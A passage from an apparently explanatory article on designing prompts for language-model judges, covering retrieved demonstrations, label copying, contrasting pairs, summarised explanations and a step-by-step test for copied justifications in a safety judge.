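Much of that benefit could come from repeating the labels of the retrieved cases. The same study tested a nearest-neighbour vote, which returns the most common label among the retrieved examples without using a language model. On one dataset the vote achieved about three quarters of the improvement that Mistral got from retrieved examples and written definitions together, and on another about nine tenths. *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) reports high agreement between such a vote and the outputs of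 GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, even when the retrieved examples had different labels.

If the retrieved cases all have the same label, the model adds little to a vote of their labels. It did no better than the vote in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, and *Beyond the Vote* (2026) found much the same with data in tables. Repeating the shared label is usually right, which is why retrieval raises accuracy. But it is wrong for a case like the harmless bathroom advice, and older models were also more likely to copy a label from an example that closely resembled the input.

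Errors in the store can spread in the same way. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), models decided whether to approve requests, such as refunds for computer games. The recorded outcomes of past cases shifted the new decisions by 42.7 percentage points when the cases were similar to the request, but by only 9.0 points when they had been retrieved for a different request. A record therefore has more influence when its case is similar to the new one, even if the record is wrong.

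The researchers had a second model decide each retrieved case again from its facts and replace the recorded outcome with its own. This removed most of the effect of deliberately reversed outcomes, but the second model also made mistakes, and the overall improvement fell short of the planned 70%. *Case as Judge* (2026), which describes the moderation system CaseLaw, similarly acknowledges that the system's performance depends on how accurate, complete, balanced and current its library of cases is.

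A compromise is to retrieve the most similar cases separately for each verdict. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) describes a set-up that finds the ten closest posts for each label. Fan, Tian and colleagues (2023) tested a version of this with GPT-3.5 in *Comparable Demonstrations are Important in In-Context Learning*. They compared five ways of choosing the 12 film reviews that the model saw before classifying reviews as positive or negative. Each accuracy figure in the table comes from 500 reviews.

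| How the 12 demonstrations were chosen | Film reviews | Yelp reviews | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 95.6% | 91.0% | 85.4% |
| Most similar | 96.3% | 83.8% | 81.6% |
| Most similar for each label | 96.3% | 91.0% | 84.4% |
| Contrasting pairs, at random | 95.4% | 94.4% | 90.8% |
| Contrasting pairs, most similar | 96.4% | 93.8% | 90.2% |

Choosing the most similar reviews as examples slightly improved results on film reviews but worsened them on reviews from elsewhere. Choosing the most similar reviews separately for each label removed most of that harm, which suggests that an uneven mix of labels had caused much of it. The methods differed much less on a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another.

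### Pairs with opposite verdicts

The last two rows of the table use contrasting pairs, made by changing as little of a text as possible to reverse its label. For instance, "I like this movie, I never get tired of watching it" becomes "I hate this movie, I am very tired of watching it". The two versions share a subject and most of their words, so the subject and the shared words can't explain the difference in labels.

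Pairs gave the best results on the Yelp and Amazon reviews. Label balance can't fully explain this, because choosing similar reviews for each label also balanced the labels. Fan and colleagues also showed GPT-3.5 four demonstrations and asked it what instruction the labels followed. Its answer was sometimes too narrow, such as judging reviews of comedies, or too vague, such as giving an overall evaluation. The rules it inferred from pairs were clearly better, and those it inferred from the most similar reviews were surprisingly poor. A developer could ask a judge the same question about a set of demonstrations to see what standard they convey.

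Alazraki and colleagues tested prompts that show a wrong and a right solution to the same problem. These work on a similar principle, although the two solutions can differ in many ways. They did better than similarly long prompts with 14 correct solutions in more than 80% of comparisons, so the benefit didn't come from length alone.

A pair for the safety judge could be a reply telling the user to mix two cleaners, labelled "unsafe", and the same reply with a warning never to mix them, labelled "safe". A judge that relied on vocabulary alone could not tell them apart. The design looks well suited to preventing copied reasons, but Fan and colleagues measured only labels and inferred rules, using a 2023 model. They also note that writing pairs by hand is expensive.

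### A rule or a summary instead of cases

A written rule gives the judge no other case to copy from, but the rule may be hard to improve. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026), five judges applied the same scoring criteria, and a model then rewrote the criteria on which they disagreed most. On one of three datasets, the judges agreed with one another more after the rewrite (Krippendorff's alpha rose by 0.069), but their agreement with experts didn't detectably change. On the other two, neither kind of agreement met the researchers' criteria for improvement. A clearer rule may only make judges apply a shared misunderstanding more consistently.

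*FLEx* presents a method that condenses explanations of past mistakes into a short piece of advice:

1. The model answers training questions without demonstrations, and a program groups its mistakes by similarity.
2. A person explains one typical mistake from each group and revises the explanation until it leads the model to the right answer.
3. GPT-4o mini writes 50 summaries of these explanations.
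4. A program selects the summary whose effect on the model's internal state is most like that of the explanations, and adds it to every new prompt.

The method needed only 4 to 11 explanations, and the summaries averaged 162 tokens. The table shows how different additions to the prompt changed average accuracy, in percentage points, compared with zero-shot chain of thought. The researchers tested 11 models on counterfactual questions (CounterBench), school arithmetic (GSM8K) and instructions about how to reason (ReasonIF).

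| Added to the prompt | CounterBench | GSM8K | ReasonIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of checked explanations | +8.7 | +1.5 | +11.8 |
| The same explanations without a summary | +2.2 | −6.0 | −2.3 |
| Summary of unchecked explanations by GPT-4o mini | −2.5 | −8.3 | −0.5 |
| Summary of correct solutions | +0.3 | −2.1 | −0.3 |
| Most similar solved question | +5.6 | +3.2 | +8.1 |

The explanations helped much more when summarised than when given in full. Models that saw the full explanations may have followed details of individual cases too closely, but the study didn't compare texts, and the prompts also differed in length. Checking the explanations also made a large difference, although the unchecked ones came from a model rather than a person.

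A retrieved solution was the best addition for arithmetic and also helped on the other two tests. Adding the summary to a prompt that already had a retrieved solution improved results by at most about two points.

For a judge, the advice might be that a warning about a danger is different from instructions for causing it. Such advice contains no facts about another case, so the judge would have less to copy, though it could still repeat the advice where it doesn't apply. None of the three tests involved judging other models' answers.

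The table below separates the one remedy that researchers have tested against copied justifications from those that are only plausible.

| Remedy | Effect on copied justifications | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out example reasons | Similarity fell from 0.152 to 0.093 | More accurate labels in mathematics |
| Balance the verdicts | Not measured | Acceptance rate close to the human rate |
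| Retrieve similar cases for each verdict | Not measured | Avoided most of the accuracy lost through ordinary retrieval |
| Decide stored cases again | Not measured | Reduced the influence of wrong verdicts |
| Use contrasting pairs | Not measured | Higher accuracy on unfamiliar reviews |
| Summarise checked explanations | Not measured | Higher accuracy on three reasoning tests |
| Clarify the written rule | Not measured | More agreement between judges on one dataset |
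| Write specific reasons | Not measured | None |

### A test to run before use

Most of these remedies haven't been proven to reduce copying, so a developer needs to test the finished prompt. The test requires cases that have human verdicts and aren't among the demonstrations. Each run should start a new conversation so that the judge's earlier answers aren't in its context.

1. Run the same prompt twice and count how many verdicts and main reasons change by themselves.
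2. Swap the demonstrations for others with the same number of cases, balance of verdicts and range of subjects, but different reasons. Count the changes again and calculate the overlap score with its swap baseline.
3. In each test case, edit the one fact that should reverse the verdict. Check whether both the verdict and the reason follow.
4. Check every fact that a justification cites against the input.
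5. Repeat the test with several sets of demonstrations, and once with none.

Ahmad and colleagues recommend testing a judge with at least four sets of examples and reporting the average result and its spread. Running the judge without examples provides a baseline, and comparing its verdicts with human ones shows whether it is accurate as well as stable.

Contrasting pairs are a good model for the edits in step 3, but a pair in the prompt should not also appear in the test. A second person should confirm that each edit reverses the correct verdict. Half of the edits should make a safe reply unsafe and half the opposite, because otherwise it would be hard to tell a judge that calls everything unsafe from one that misses harm. A few edits should also change something irrelevant, such as replacing a bathroom with a kitchen, to catch a judge that reverses its verdict after any change.

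Step 4 needs a person or a second model to read the text, because counting shared words is not enough.

### A constructed result

Suppose a judge gives the right verdict on 100 cases, and someone then edits each case so that the verdict should reverse. The verdict reverses in 70 cases. In 18 of the 30 failures, the justification still cites the fact that the edit removed. For example, it says that the reply tells the user to mix two cleaners, although the edited reply says never to mix them.

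Those 18 justifications are false, so the judge did not base them on an accurate reading of the edited text. They make up 60% of the failures, but with only 30 failures the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 75%. In the other 12 failures, the judge may have noticed the change and misapplied the standard. Or it may have found another danger that still makes the reply unsafe, in which case the edit was faulty. The reasons in the 70 successes need checking too.

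The result doesn't show that the judge copied anything from the demonstrations. The judge may have learned in training that replies about cleaners and gas are usually dangerous, or it may have misread the words that remain in the warning. To find out whether the demonstrations are responsible, the developer has to change them and leave the edited cases unchanged.

Suppose that after the swap, 14 of the 18 false citations disappear and one new one appears, leaving five. If the swap made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 1 would occur by chance about once in a thousand tests. If few citations also changed when the same prompt was run twice, the original demonstrations probably caused most of the false ones. The evidence of copying would be even stronger if the judge now gave false reasons from the new demonstrations, such as claiming that the advice on cleaners "could lead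 to an overdose".

If 17 false citations remain after the swap, and about as many appear with no examples, the original examples are probably not the main cause. Rewriting them would then do little good, so the developer should try a different model or a clearer rule.

The developer should keep the test cases and rerun them whenever the model changes. Fox and colleagues retested Google's Gemini after an update from version 2.5 Flash to 3 Flash. It again classified 7 of the 12 exercises correctly, but three answers that had been right were now wrong, and three that had been wrong were now right. Comparing only the totals would not have revealed these changes.
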